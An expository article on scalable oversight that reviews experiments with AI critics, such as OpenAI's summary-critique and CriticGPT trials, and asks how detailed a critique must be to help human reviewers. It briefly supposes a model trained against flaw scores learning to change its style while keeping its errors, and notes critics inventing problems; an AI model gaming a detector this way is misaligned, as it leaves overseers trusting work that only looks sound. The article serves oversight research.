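# How specific AI-written critiques must be to help human overseers

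## What a critique can tell a reviewer

An AI critic is a model that looks for flaws in a piece of work, such as an answer, a program or a summary. The work often comes from another AI model and sometimes from the critic itself. A critique consists of one or more points, each claiming one flaw. The reviewer, or overseer, is the person who must judge the work, with or without the critique. AI critics are part of scalable oversight, a research field that studies how people can judge AI output accurately even when it is too long or difficult for them to check alone.

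Much of language model training depends on human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that people rate highly. If the raters miss an error, training rewards it. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) notes that people rarely catch all the mistakes in a large program or a long essay, so a model may learn to produce work that looks good but contains the errors people overlook. Missed errors also matter after training, whenever somebody has to decide whether to use what a model wrote.

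### Why checking a claimed flaw should be easier

When an AI critic points out a flaw, the reviewer no longer has to find it but still has to decide whether it is real. The critique helps only if checking a claimed flaw is easier than finding one. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) state this assumption in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, giving the example that verifying a bug in code is easier than finding bugs.

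To declare a program correct, a reviewer has to rule out errors on every line and for every input, but to confirm a claimed error, they need only one line and one input on which the program fails. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) bases a method of comparing models on this difference. It defines a critique as a claim together with a witness, which is proof of the error that a person can check against a short excerpt of the answer, such as a counterexample to a lemma, a failing test or an algebra slip on a particular line. There may be nobody available who can confirm that a 50-page proof is valid throughout, but a reviewer can often check whether one disputed step follows from the step before it.

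The guarantee is one-sided, as Marro and colleagues point out. A confirmed witness shows that the answer is wrong, but if no critic produces one, the answer may still be wrong. Some kinds of work, such as judging the quality of an essay's style, also offer no such witnesses.

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether people find it easier to judge criticism than to do the work, using 32 graduates and sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. On school mathematics, participants who answered directly were right 66% of the time. Those who first read and criticised two other people's answers were right 82.5% of the time, and those who judged two such criticisms were right 91% of the time. Each task took about 15 minutes per question. Part of the rise comes from having more of other people's work to lean on. When the researchers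 put comparable total effort into independent answers and took a majority vote, the vote was right 82% of the time, so judging criticisms still had an advantage, but a smaller one.

The results were weaker when AI models wrote the answers and criticisms, which is the case that matters here. On harder mathematics questions, participants who judged a small model's criticisms of its own answers were right 56% of the time, against 53% for participants who judged the answers directly. With a larger model, the figures were 70% and 69%, a difference of about one question in 64. The small model's gain was larger on an English test, from 59% to 67%. The models were from the Qwen2.5 family, which is well behind current models, and a multiple-choice question is a poor proxy for a large piece of software. The assumption looks sound for people judging each other's work but only modestly supported for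 people judging AI critiques, at least when the critiques are free-form arguments without a witness.

### What a point can specify

A single point in a critique can convey several different things:

- that a flaw exists
- where it is
- what kind of flaw it is
- why it is wrong
- how much it matters
- what evidence shows it
- how to fix it

A warning (or flag) indicates only that the output is probably flawed. A highlight marks the passage containing the suspected error but doesn't explain it. An explanation is the critic's account of what is wrong and why. Evidence is material the reviewer can check directly, such as a quoted source or a failing test. The critic may also give a verdict on the whole output, such as "inaccurate".

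In practice, a critique can provide one of these kinds of information without the others. A failing test shows that a program is broken but not which line is at fault, and a corrected line can come without an explanation. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, gave 15 language models pairs of medical notes that differed by one sentence, which was wrong in one note and right in the other. The models saw each note separately. In most of the cases where a model said that both notes contained an error, it had cited the right sentence in the faulty one. A reviewer who saw only the sentences it highlighted would have overrated its ability to judge whether a note contained an error. These were open models of up to 70 billion parameters, tested without examples, so the failure rates may not hold for the strongest current systems.

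Detecting an error and correcting it are also separate abilities. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), an older Claude model detected only 10% of its errors and GPT-3.5 detected 82%, yet both corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a DeepSeek model. A chain of reasoning can contain a false step and still reach the right answer, so annotators for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) judged a model's final answer separately from the location of its first false step. Severity needs its own judgment too. *FEANEL* (2025), a test of how well models analyse errors in school essays, requires a severity rating from 1 to 5 for each error, along with its type and an explanation.

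A critique's length is a poor guide to how much it tells a reviewer. A paragraph on the general dangers of mutable data may give a programmer less to check than one line naming an input that breaks the program. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a model's explanation of its answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. The experiment tested explanations of answers, but a long critique could plausibly seem more credible than it should in the same way.

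### One bug at every level

A small programming error shows what each kind of detail does for the reviewer. It comes from McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, who paid contractors to plant bugs in model-written code. A user had asked for a Python function that makes a list of n lists. After one contractor's edit, the function looked like this:

```python
def n_lists(n):
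    return [[]] * n
```

The expression `[[]]` is a list that contains one empty list. Multiplying it by n creates a list of n references to that same inner list. The Python documentation's *2.2.6 Sequence Types* demonstrates this with three lists, where appending the number 3 to one adds it to all three, and notes that this behaviour "often haunts new Python programmers".

The bug is instructive because the function appears to work. Printing `n_lists(3)` gives `[[], [], []]`, as the user would expect, and a test that compares the output with three empty lists passes. The bug shows only when someone changes one of the lists.

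A reviewer dealing with such a bug has to find the faulty place, understand what is wrong there, and verify that the fault is real. The table adds one element to the critique at each step and shows how much of this work remains.

| What the critique adds | Example | What the reviewer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | "This function is probably wrong." | Search the code, understand the fault, verify it |
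| Place | A highlight on `[[]] * n` | Work out what could be wrong with the expression, then verify it |
| Kind | "Shared-reference error" | Work out how the error arises here, then verify it |
| Explanation | "All n entries refer to one list, so appending to one changes them all." | Verify that Python behaves this way |
| Severity | "Serious: a caller who fills the lists separately gets wrong data." | Verify the behaviour and judge whether callers will do this |
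| Evidence | "After `x = n_lists(3)` and `x[0].append(3)`, `x` is `[[3], [3], [3]]`." | Run two lines and decide whether the user wanted separate lists |
| Fix | `return [[] for _ in range(n)]` | Check that the new line cures the fault and causes no other |

A reviewer can search a function this short in almost no time, so the example understates how much a highlight can help. In a program of several thousand lines, finding the right place could be most of the work. The example does show how little a highlight helps a reviewer who lacks the relevant knowledge. Someone who doesn't know about shared references may look at `[[]] * n`, print the result, see three empty lists and dismiss a correct critique.

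Programmers had this difficulty well before language models. In *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011), Parnin and Orso gave graduate students a tool that ranked lines of code by how suspicious they were. In the usable logs, ten students clicked on the faulty line, but only one of them then stopped using the tool. The others continued for another ten minutes on average, and spent 61% of their time inspecting lines after they had already seen the right one. Ten students is a very small sample, and the tool presented the line as one candidate among many rather than as a definite error. Still, the result is direct evidence that reaching the faulty line and understanding the fault are separate tasks.

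An accurate explanation gives the reviewer an understanding of the problem. The sample critique in McAleese and colleagues correctly explains that the code creates multiple references to the same list, but adds that editing any element will change all the lists. Taken literally, that is too broad, because the assignment `x[0] = [3]` puts a new list in the first position and leaves the others unchanged. A careful reviewer who tried that assignment could reject the critique's correct point because of one imprecise sentence.

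Now suppose a critic attaches the same explanation to the correct version of the function, `[[] for _ in range(n)]`. This is a false alarm, a point that claims a nonexistent flaw (papers on language models also call it a hallucinated problem). The explanation reads as well as it did before, and a reviewer who half remembers something about shared lists may accept it. The two-line test shows that the claim is wrong, since appending to the first list now gives `[[3], [], []]`. Evidence is valuable because it comes out differently when the claim is false, whereas an explanation can be just as fluent.

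Even a decisive test shows only how the program behaves. The reviewer must still judge whether that behaviour is a flaw, which depends on what the user wanted. The answer is fairly obvious here, but it often is not for the larger tasks that people now give to coding agents. *The Verification Horizon*, a 2026 paper on how to reward such agents, argues that verifying their solutions has become harder than producing them, partly because the user's intent is never fully specified.

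A check that is easy for a computer can be hard for a person. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, model a reviewer whose reliability depends on effort, expertise and the mental load of each check. Comparing two entries in a conference schedule is easy, while verifying a long proof in one pass may exceed the reviewer's attention or knowledge. They prove that if small checks are light enough, a series of them can meet a set standard of reliability that one large check requiring the same total effort does not. However, each added check also gives the reviewer another chance to make a mistake about a true claim. The result is mathematical, and the mental loads in their worked example are assumed, so it gives designers a reason to prefer small checks but does not establish how small they should be.

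### What the reviewer has to decide

How much of this detail is useful depends on the task. A reviewer may have to list the flaws in an output, score it, choose between two outputs, or decide whether to release one.

When a reviewer is listing flaws, every real flaw counts, and the reviewer needs to know at least where it is and what is wrong. When the reviewer is giving a score, severity matters more. A critique of `n_lists` might also complain that the function's name is not very descriptive. This is a nitpick, a point that is correct but too minor to matter, and half a dozen nitpicks can make good work look bad. When the reviewer is choosing between two outputs, a flaw that both share doesn't help, and if the critic examined only one output, the reviewer may prefer the other just because it drew no complaints. When the reviewer is deciding whether to release the work, one confirmed serious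 flaw may be enough to hold it back. Approving the work is harder because it depends on what the critic failed to find.

Precision and recall measure these two sides of a critic's performance. Precision is the share of the critic's points that are real flaws, and recall is the share of the real flaws that the critic reports. If a program has four flaws and the critic makes five points, three of them real and distinct, its precision is 60% and its recall is 75%. It is not obvious in general which matters more. McAleese and colleagues ask whether a critique that describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim is better than one that offers two minor quibbles and no errors. Their raters scored the elements separately, including whether the critique caught a particular bug known beforehand (a reference flaw) and whether it contained invented problems or nitpicks. Longer critiques tended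 to have better coverage but also more invented problems and nitpicks.

Precision and recall describe the critic, while over-reliance and under-reliance describe how the reviewer uses it. Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means failing to follow it when it is right. A reviewer over-relies by accepting a false alarm, or by approving a faulty program because the critic had no objections. The reviewer who printed three empty lists and dismissed the highlight under-relied. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these errors, adds that going along with an accurate system on everything is not appropriate reliance either, since the person is merely complying. Someone who does this will also follow the system when it is wrong.

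Both errors occur in practice, and their rates depend on what the AI presents. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with AI advice. The teams missed 3.9% of the opportunities to benefit from correct advice, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. The second rate rose above 10% when two AI systems agreed on a wrong answer. The teams received answers rather than critiques, but a reviewer who sees two critics make the same false point is in a similar position.

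An experienced Python programmer may need only the highlight on `[[]] * n`, not three sentences of explanation. A beginner asked to score the same function probably needs the explanation and the test, and a manager deciding on release may want to know first how serious the fault is. Each element added to a critique takes time to read and could be wrong, so anyone designing a critic has to decide how much detail suits each reviewer and task.

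## What detailed critiques added in the first human trials

Two OpenAI trials, one on summaries in 2022 and one on code in 2024, supplied much of the early evidence on whether written critiques help people judge AI output. In both trials, the critic described particular flaws in words, which gave reviewers more information than a warning or a highlight would have. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites both trials for the claim that critiques help human evaluators find flaws, and adds that critics can invent problems.

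### Finding flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues asked contractors, whom OpenAI paid by the hour, to review summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and the texts were roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words long. The contractors had no time limit and had to write down every flaw they could think of, grade its severity, and rate the summary from 1 to 7. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from a fine-tuned language model, ranked by the model's own score for how helpful each was likely to be. Those who saw critiques could adopt one with a click and then edit it.

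The critic model wrote some of the summaries. People wrote the rest, some honestly and some with a deliberate flaw meant to be hard to spot. For each of these three kinds, one reviewer worked with the critiques and another worked without them.

Reviewers shown the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than unassisted reviewers and took hardly any longer. They edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted. They also rated the work lower. On model-written summaries, they found a flaw in 78% of cases and gave an average rating of 4.9, compared with 54% and 5.6 for unassisted reviewers.

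Saunders and colleagues used the deliberately flawed summaries to check whether assisted reviewers listed more flaws simply because they accepted whatever the model suggested. The people who had planted the flaws read the reviews and found that assisted reviewers caught the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted reviewers. They also judged the reviewers' other points and found about the same share valid with help (71%) as without it (73%).

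The number of invalid points can grow even when their share stays steady. Valid points rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which together with the two percentages implies that invalid points rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. Anyone who had to respond to every point would have more invalid ones to answer. Even with help, reviewers missed the planted flaw more than half the time. The 45% figure doesn't separate cases where the critic never mentioned the flaw from cases where the reviewer passed over a correct critique.

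Most of the additional points were minor, and most concerned something the summary had left out, although reviewers also found more major and critical flaws. The critiques could be trivial. In one randomly chosen sample from a related test, the model had summarised an article about the US Secretary of State's views on human rights. After the researchers removed duplicates, five critiques remained, all about the misspelling of "principles" as "principals". A human rater marked three of them as helpful.

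The trial is better evidence that critiques help reviewers with flaws they miss through carelessness than with flaws they are unable to find. A person needs at most ten minutes to judge one of these summaries, and Saunders and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to harder tasks. They had also trained the critic on critiques from the same pool of contractors, so it largely reminded people of things they or their colleagues would have noticed by reading more carefully. Overseers of current systems often face work they could not fully assess however careful they were.

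### Reviewing code with comments on quoted lines

The second trial used harder material. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family, to review Python code that ChatGPT had written for its users. Its critiques quote four pieces of the code on average, with a comment under each.

In one published example, ChatGPT wrote a function that was supposed to open files only inside a directory called `/safedir`. The code checked whether the file's path began with that text. CriticGPT quoted the check and commented that users could bypass it with symbolic links (files that point to other locations) or similarly named directories. For example, the path `/safedir_old/secret.txt` would pass. CriticGPT recommended `os.path.commonpath`, a function that compares whole directory names.

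This comment locates the fault, explains it, describes two ways to exploit it and recommends a fix, but it still needs checking. The recommended function blocks the similarly named directory but doesn't guard against symbolic links, because it compares only the text of the paths. The same critique also lists as a problem that the function opens files only for reading, and McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the critique overstates the severity of its other points.

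The reviewers came from the pool of contractors who rated answers for ChatGPT's training. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. They could run the code and consult manuals. Assisted reviewers started with CriticGPT's critique already in the box for their own. They often kept or deleted its comments, and less often reworded them or added new ones.

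Other contractors then compared four critiques of the same code side by side, without knowing who or what had written them. They could also see a description of a known bug in the code. Contractors had planted some of these bugs, and the others were natural ChatGPT errors that an earlier rater had caught.

Assisted reviewers left out fewer clear and severe problems than unassisted reviewers did, but no fewer than CriticGPT did alone. They made fewer false claims and raised fewer nitpicks than CriticGPT alone, though more than unassisted reviewers.

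The overall ratings show the same limit on what people added. On the natural errors, raters preferred assisted critiques to unassisted human ones in 60.4% of comparisons, and CriticGPT's unedited critiques to unassisted human ones in 62.8%. The margins of error overlap, so the ratings give no sign that human editing improved the critiques overall. People mainly filtered out false alarms, which is useful but a smaller role than the phrase "human-machine team" suggests. Starting from a finished critique may have discouraged them from searching further, but the trial did not test this because it had no group that reviewed the code before seeing the critique.

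McAleese and colleagues attributed the poor performance of unassisted people mostly to short reviews with few comments, then to gaps in knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with a particular Python library, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. If they are right, CriticGPT helped partly by getting people to submit longer reviews, and stricter instructions might have achieved some of that without AI. Missing knowledge is harder to supply without AI, and a comment supplies it only if it explains the fault well enough for someone who doesn't know the library.

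The trial measured the quality of written reviews and did not directly measure whether reviewers judged the code correctly. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would produce better training data and so better models. They note that this could fail if a critic introduces consistent biases of its own into people's ratings.

### Rechecking answers that people had called flawless

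McAleese and colleagues also applied a version of CriticGPT to a large set of ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a first annotator had rated "flawless". Whenever a critique described a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the answers that a first contractor had called flawless.

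The two percentages describe different groups of answers, so they don't show that critiques made reviewers four times as good at spotting overlooked problems. The 6% comes from "flawless" answers in general. The 24% comes only from those in which the critic had reported a problem, and a critic with any skill will pick out answers that are worse than average.

Selection alone could raise the share of answers that reviewers mark down. To take an invented example, suppose a careful second reviewer would mark down 60 of 1,000 "flawless" answers, or 6%. The critic names a problem in 200 answers, including 48 of those 60. Reviewers who rechecked those 200 without seeing the critiques would then mark down 48, or 24%. The critic helped by choosing which answers to recheck, but what it wrote about them contributed nothing, so a bare warning would have worked equally well.

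The real result probably reflects both the critic's selection of answers and the help its critiques gave reviewers. To separate these effects, researchers would have to give the selected answers to two groups of reviewers and show the critiques to only one group. The 24% figure also means that in about three-quarters of the cases where the critic named a problem, the reviewer did not confirm one that substantially lowered the rating. Finding one serious problem in every four answers may be a good rate for deciding which training data to recheck, but it would be a poor one if people accepted the critic's claims without checking.

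### Choosing the better of two answers

Both teams also tested whether critiques help people choose between two answers, and both got weak results. Saunders and colleagues tried this task before they turned to finding flaws. They used the combined judgment of five unassisted people as a proxy for the truth and tested whether critiques brought a single reviewer closer to it. Human-written critiques produced a statistically significant improvement, but the improvement from model-written critiques was small and could have been due to chance. The researchers dropped the task because measuring any effect required so much labelling.

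McAleese and colleagues could judge correctness more reliably. They collected pairs of ChatGPT solutions to difficult programming-competition problems, where one solution passed the tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and could not run the code. Seeing a critique of each solution made no significant difference, and the researchers called their results "broadly negative".

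The researchers suspect that the critic was too weak. They had to generate many attempts to get a correct solution to a hard problem, but the critic got only one attempt at each critique and couldn't find the bugs. It was also an early model without the search method that the team later added to CriticGPT. Human-written critiques succeeded in the earlier trial, which fits this explanation because it suggests that a critique can help people choose when its content is good enough. Current critics are far more capable, so a repeat of the programming trial could well turn out differently.

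Finding more flaws does not guarantee a better decision. A reviewer with four accurate criticisms of one solution and two of the other still has to work out which of the six flaws would make a program fail.

### Later trials

For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 experts grade more than 5,000 AI-written proofs for difficult mathematics problems as correct or incorrect. The experts had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. After several hundred proofs, the researchers began showing the experts summaries in which o4-mini, an OpenAI model, flagged possible gaps and missing steps. The researchers told the model not to give a verdict.

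The experts reported that the summaries made them considerably faster and better at detecting errors. To check whether the summaries were swaying the experts, the researchers compared the experts' grades with o4-mini's verdicts before and after the summaries were introduced, and found no significant difference in how often they agreed. This is some evidence that the experts weren't simply deferring to the model, but it doesn't show that they became more accurate, since nobody graded the same proofs with and without the summaries. The experts also had little room to improve. When two of them graded the same proof, they agreed 90% of the time, from which Dekoninck and colleagues estimate an individual error rate of about 5%. Most disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error, which a list of possible problems should make less likely.

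The experiment by Wen and colleagues did measure accuracy, and most of the improvement came from the AI's answers rather than its critiques. Participants working alone got 34% of the harder English questions right. Seeing two answers from the larger model raised this to 67%, and adding the model's critiques of those answers lowered it to 64%. The other comparisons, on mathematics and with the smaller model, showed the modest gains already described. Adding the model's critiques of its own critiques lowered accuracy in three cases out of four. None of the changes from adding critiques exceeded five questions out of 64, so they may be mostly noise. A large benefit from critiques would probably have shown up, though, and the result is consistent with *Confirmation bias* (2025), which found it difficult to help judges who know that the AI is usually right.

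McAleese and colleagues had warned that a single critique may be much weaker than a procedure with several steps, such as a debate in which two AI models argue for different answers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges were right 41% of the time before the debate and 58% afterwards. On related subtopics, their accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, but the statistical test did not support a real effect. Because these results compare the judges with their own earlier beliefs, they don't show whether a debate helps more than one good critique would.

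Giving the same critique to several reviewers may also make their judgments less independent. In a small feasibility study for *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a conference paper and then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The narrower range could mean that the critique resolved some disagreements, or that it anchored all four people to one view. Ratings of one paper aren't enough to tell which, and the authors treat anchoring as an open design problem. The risk seems greater for organisations that have several people review AI output so that each can catch what the others miss.

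Help with finding flaws can take forms other than written criticism. In a controlled study for *ExCritique* (2026), people identified more faulty AI explanations with an interactive visual tool than with a baseline tool, even in a short session.

All this evidence comes from experiments or from building research datasets. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. Companies may use them without saying so publicly, but outsiders have no results from daily use, where the same person might read critiques for months.

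### How much the detail itself contributed

Neither OpenAI trial showed people the same flaw at different levels of detail. Reviewers received full written critiques or none, so the results can't show whether a shorter message would have been enough. Saunders and colleagues say they did not compare critiques with other forms of assistance.

They came closest in a side experiment with quotations. They retrained their model to support its critiques with quotes from the text or the summary, which were highlighted when the reviewer clicked on a critique. The quotes did not help reviewers find more flaws, but they saved a little under a minute on a task that took about six. A much cruder method, which highlighted the longest run of characters shared by the critique and the text, saved almost as much time. Reviewers apparently had no trouble judging the critiques once they had found the right passage.

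The number of critiques mattered more than the quotes did. In an early version of the trial, reviewers found an average of 0.74 flaws per summary on their own, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight. They took roughly the same time in each case.

The critiques varied in how specific they were. Saunders and colleagues had told the people who wrote the training examples to avoid broad remarks such as "This answer could be better", but the model still produced some. One critique of a summary about coronavirus measures in Los Angeles was that the article never described a navy ship as moving people away from hotspots. A human rater marked this as helpful and rejected another critique that read "This is inaccurate and should be omitted", which doesn't identify the inaccuracy. However, the rater accepted a vague complaint about unnecessary information, perhaps because it was easy to confirm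 by reading the summary. This is only one sample, but it suggests that how much detail a critique needs depends partly on how obvious the flaw is once someone mentions it.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) later compared different kinds of help more directly. People checked AI answers against source documents using AI-written explanations, retrieved passages, or the document alone. Both kinds of help made people faster, but those who read the explanations relied more on the AI's answers and missed more of the wrong ones. Retrieved passages were a good compromise for simple checks, but complex checks may still require the whole document. The explanations were not critiques, and text that points out flaws may affect readers differently. Still, the results fit the finding in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) that showing people only the evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm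 when it was wrong.

The code trial also leaves a gap because its programs were short and none extended over several files. McAleese and colleagues note that real bugs can be spread across many lines and may be hard to locate or explain, but they did not investigate such bugs. AI agents now write and change large bodies of software, where a fault may come from two modules that each look correct but rely on different assumptions about the same data. If a critic must attach each comment to one quoted passage, no single passage is the right place for that fault, and the comment would have to explain how the two modules interact before a reviewer could check it.

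## Warning that something is wrong without saying what

A critic that can't explain how two modules conflict may still be able to signal that the program probably contains a bug. The signal could be a yes-or-no warning or a score, such as an estimated 80% chance that the output is flawed.

A warning that doesn't say what is wrong is quick to produce. Saunders and colleagues asked their model whether there were any critiques of an answer and recorded how much probability it put on "Yes" rather than "No". A written critique takes longer to generate, and somebody then has to read and check it. The scores can also rank outputs, so an organisation with time to review 50 outputs out of 1,000 can start with the most suspicious.

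A yes-or-no warning can be accurate and still be of little use. People found at least one flaw in nearly 70% of the summaries by the best model in the study, so a perfect detector would have flagged all of those and barely narrowed down what to review. A score is more useful because it lets reviewers rank the summaries, but the score in this study reflected only how likely a flaw was, not how serious. A summary that almost certainly omits a trivial detail would rank above one with an even chance of a dangerous error.

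The best argument for warnings without explanations is that a critic may detect a flaw but be unable to describe it. Saunders and colleagues tested this by comparing a model's flaw scores with its critiques.

### Comparing flaw scores with critiques

The researchers trained the same model to write answers, judge whether an answer had flaws, and write critiques, which they called generation, discrimination and critique. Because one model did all three, differences between these abilities could not come from comparing a strong model with a weak one.

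One of their examples is a story about a quiet, hard-working king, which ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve". Asked to summarise the setting, a model placed the story in a medieval kingdom and missed that it takes place in a video game. Suppose the model also writes a second summary that mentions the game. The comparison then works like this:

1. For generation, pick one of the two summaries at random. Its average quality is the baseline.
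2. For discrimination, get the model's flaw score for each summary and keep the summary with the lower score.
3. For critique, have the model criticise each summary, even if it seems perfect. A person judges whether each criticism is valid and how severe the flaw is. Keep the summary with the less severe valid criticism.
4. Have people rate the summaries that each method picked.

Both summaries answer the same question, so the model can't do well merely by recognising which questions are hard. One way to express the result is as the percentage of the time the chosen answer beats the baseline, counting a tie as half a win. Choosing at random scores 50%, and choosing perfectly between two answers scores only 75%, because half the time the baseline is also the better answer and the two tie. With N answers to choose from, the maximum is 1 − 1/(2N).

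If flaw scores are better than critiques for picking good answers, the model has information about quality that its critiques don't convey. Saunders and colleagues call this difference the gap between discrimination and critique. Whether scores or critiques worked better depended on the task.

| Task | What a valid critique had to contain | Which picked better answers |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising one aspect of a text | Any real flaw in the summary | Flaw scores |
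| 3-SAT, a logic puzzle: set each variable to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds | A clause that does not hold | Flaw scores |
| Adding two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Critiques |
| RACE, a reading test with multiple-choice questions | A wrongly answered question and its correct answer | Critiques |

On summaries, the gap between critiques and flaw scores stayed roughly the same from the smallest model to the largest. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their flaw scores also improved. On most of the artificial tasks, the gap may have moved in favour of critiques as models grew, though on the reading test it moved the other way.

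The method gives critiques an advantage over flaw scores because it checks only the critiques. On the artificial tasks, a program that knew the right answers discarded every invalid critique, so a model could guess that a particular digit was wrong without being penalized for a bad guess. Saunders and colleagues suspect that this explains why critiques did better than flaw scores on addition and reading, but they didn't investigate. The advantage would also exist in real oversight, provided the reviewer can check each point as reliably as the program did.

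That makes the result on summaries more striking, since flaw scores led to better choices even though people were filtering the critiques. People chose better when they judged eight critiques per summary instead of one, but still seemed to fall short of the flaw scores, so the model's single attempt at each critique was not the only cause.

These were 2022 models trained to imitate human examples. Current models can reason at length before scoring, which may amount to drafting a critique first, so the gap could be smaller now. Anyone building a critic would have to measure the gap again for their own model and task.

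### Why a model may detect a flaw it cannot state

Sometimes the flaw is easy to state, but the model fails to find it. The 3-SAT result looks like an example. A complete critique names one failed clause in one line, and anyone can confirm it by checking the values of three variables. The model's flaw scores must have reflected some broader pattern in the wrong answers, without the model reliably identifying the clause that failed. More computing time or a better search might turn this kind of warning into a critique.

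Other judgments are hard to put into words. Saunders and colleagues point out that people can tell cats from dogs at a glance but may struggle to explain why a particular photo shows a cat rather than a dog. Someone who knows how to smile for a camera may be unable to say why another person's smile looks false. A model's judgment may similarly rest on many weak statistical clues, none of which would persuade a reviewer by itself.

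A flaw score can also be right for reasons unrelated to the flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that their model might have recognised a contractor's writing style and learned that this person's summaries tended to have more flaws, but they did not test this. Their suggestion couldn't explain the 3-SAT result, since the artificial tasks contain no such clues.

A warning based on style might still be useful for choosing which outputs to check, but it would be poor evidence against any particular output, because a careful summary written in a careless writer's style would also trigger the warning. It could also stop working if developers trained a model to get low flaw scores, since the model might learn to change its style and keep its errors. The score would then favour work that only looks sound. Saunders and colleagues raise a similar concern about selecting answers with a detector trained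 on flawed human labels.

A detector trained on human labels can also miss flaws that people don't know about. Suppose nobody has discovered a common security vulnerability. People would have labelled code containing it as sound, so the detector would not have been trained to flag it. A critic that had learned what kinds of claims people can confirm might still describe the vulnerability, and a programmer could then verify it. In this case the critique would reveal a flaw that the warning missed, the reverse of what happened with summaries.

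Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that their approach offers no way to reveal problems that a model can't put into words, and that the gap could remain large even after much work to narrow it. A warning may be the only signal overseers get of those problems, and they need some way to act on it.

### What a reviewer can do with a warning

A reviewer who receives only a warning must still search the whole output. If the search finds nothing, the reviewer can't tell whether the warning was a false alarm or they missed a flaw.

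A reviewer who prints the result of `n_lists(3)` sees three empty lists whether the warning is right (`[[]] * n`) or a false alarm (`[[] for _ in range(n)]`). Changing one of the lists would separate the two versions, because in the buggy one the other lists would change too, but the warning doesn't mention that test.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 60 of 100 warnings are correct and that reviewers find the flaw in half of the faulty outputs. They confirm 30 warnings and find nothing in the other 70 outputs. Of those 70, 30 are faulty, so a reviewer who approves an output after finding no flaw is wrong 43% of the time. Assuming that reviewers find half the flaws may be optimistic, since unassisted reviewers in the summary trial missed most of the planted ones.

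Saunders and colleagues did not test how people perform with a flaw score alone. In their comparison, they used the score to select an answer automatically. In their trial with reviewers, each score rated how helpful a critique was likely to be and always appeared next to that critique. The comparison therefore shows that a score can contain useful information, but not whether seeing it would help a person make better decisions.

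Much of the benefit of rechecking "flawless" ChatGPT answers may have come from choosing which answers to recheck, which needs only a warning. In Parnin and Orso's debugging study, students struggled even with far more than a warning. Warnings probably help people decide what to check much more than they help them check it.

A direct test would give the same outputs to four groups of reviewers: one working unaided, one shown accurate warnings, one shown warnings placed at random, and one shown full critiques. McAleese and colleagues blamed unassisted reviewers' poor results mostly on short reviews, so any warning, even a misplaced one, might help by prompting people to look harder. If random warnings worked as well as accurate ones, the benefit would come from the extra effort, and telling reviewers to spend more time might achieve the same. The test should also count how often each group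 rejects sound work, since people who expect a flaw may convince themselves they have found one.

### Judging research proposals

All of this assumes that the critic can tell good work from bad, which the best models can barely do on some tasks. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer.

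Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote the proposals in response to questions about open research problems. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs where a researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time.

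The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others ranged down to about 41%. Guessing would give 50%. Because there were so few pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about ten points either way, and only Fable 5's score was distinguishable from chance, though narrowly. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

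In a harder version, the models scored each proposal on its own, which is closer to what a critic must do before warning about a single output. Fable 5's scores ranked the proposals correctly 58% of the time at its highest reasoning effort and 46% at its lowest. A warning system built on such scores would be little better than random selection.

The models' mistakes suggest that asking them for more detail would not have solved the problem. The models, like the researchers, were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. Their written justifications suggest that they still based 42% of their predictions on this when both proposals answered the same question, compared with 5% when the proposals answered different questions. Hiding the question improved accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs that shared one. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the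 other 74 pairs but, judging from its overall score, on only about a quarter of those 18.

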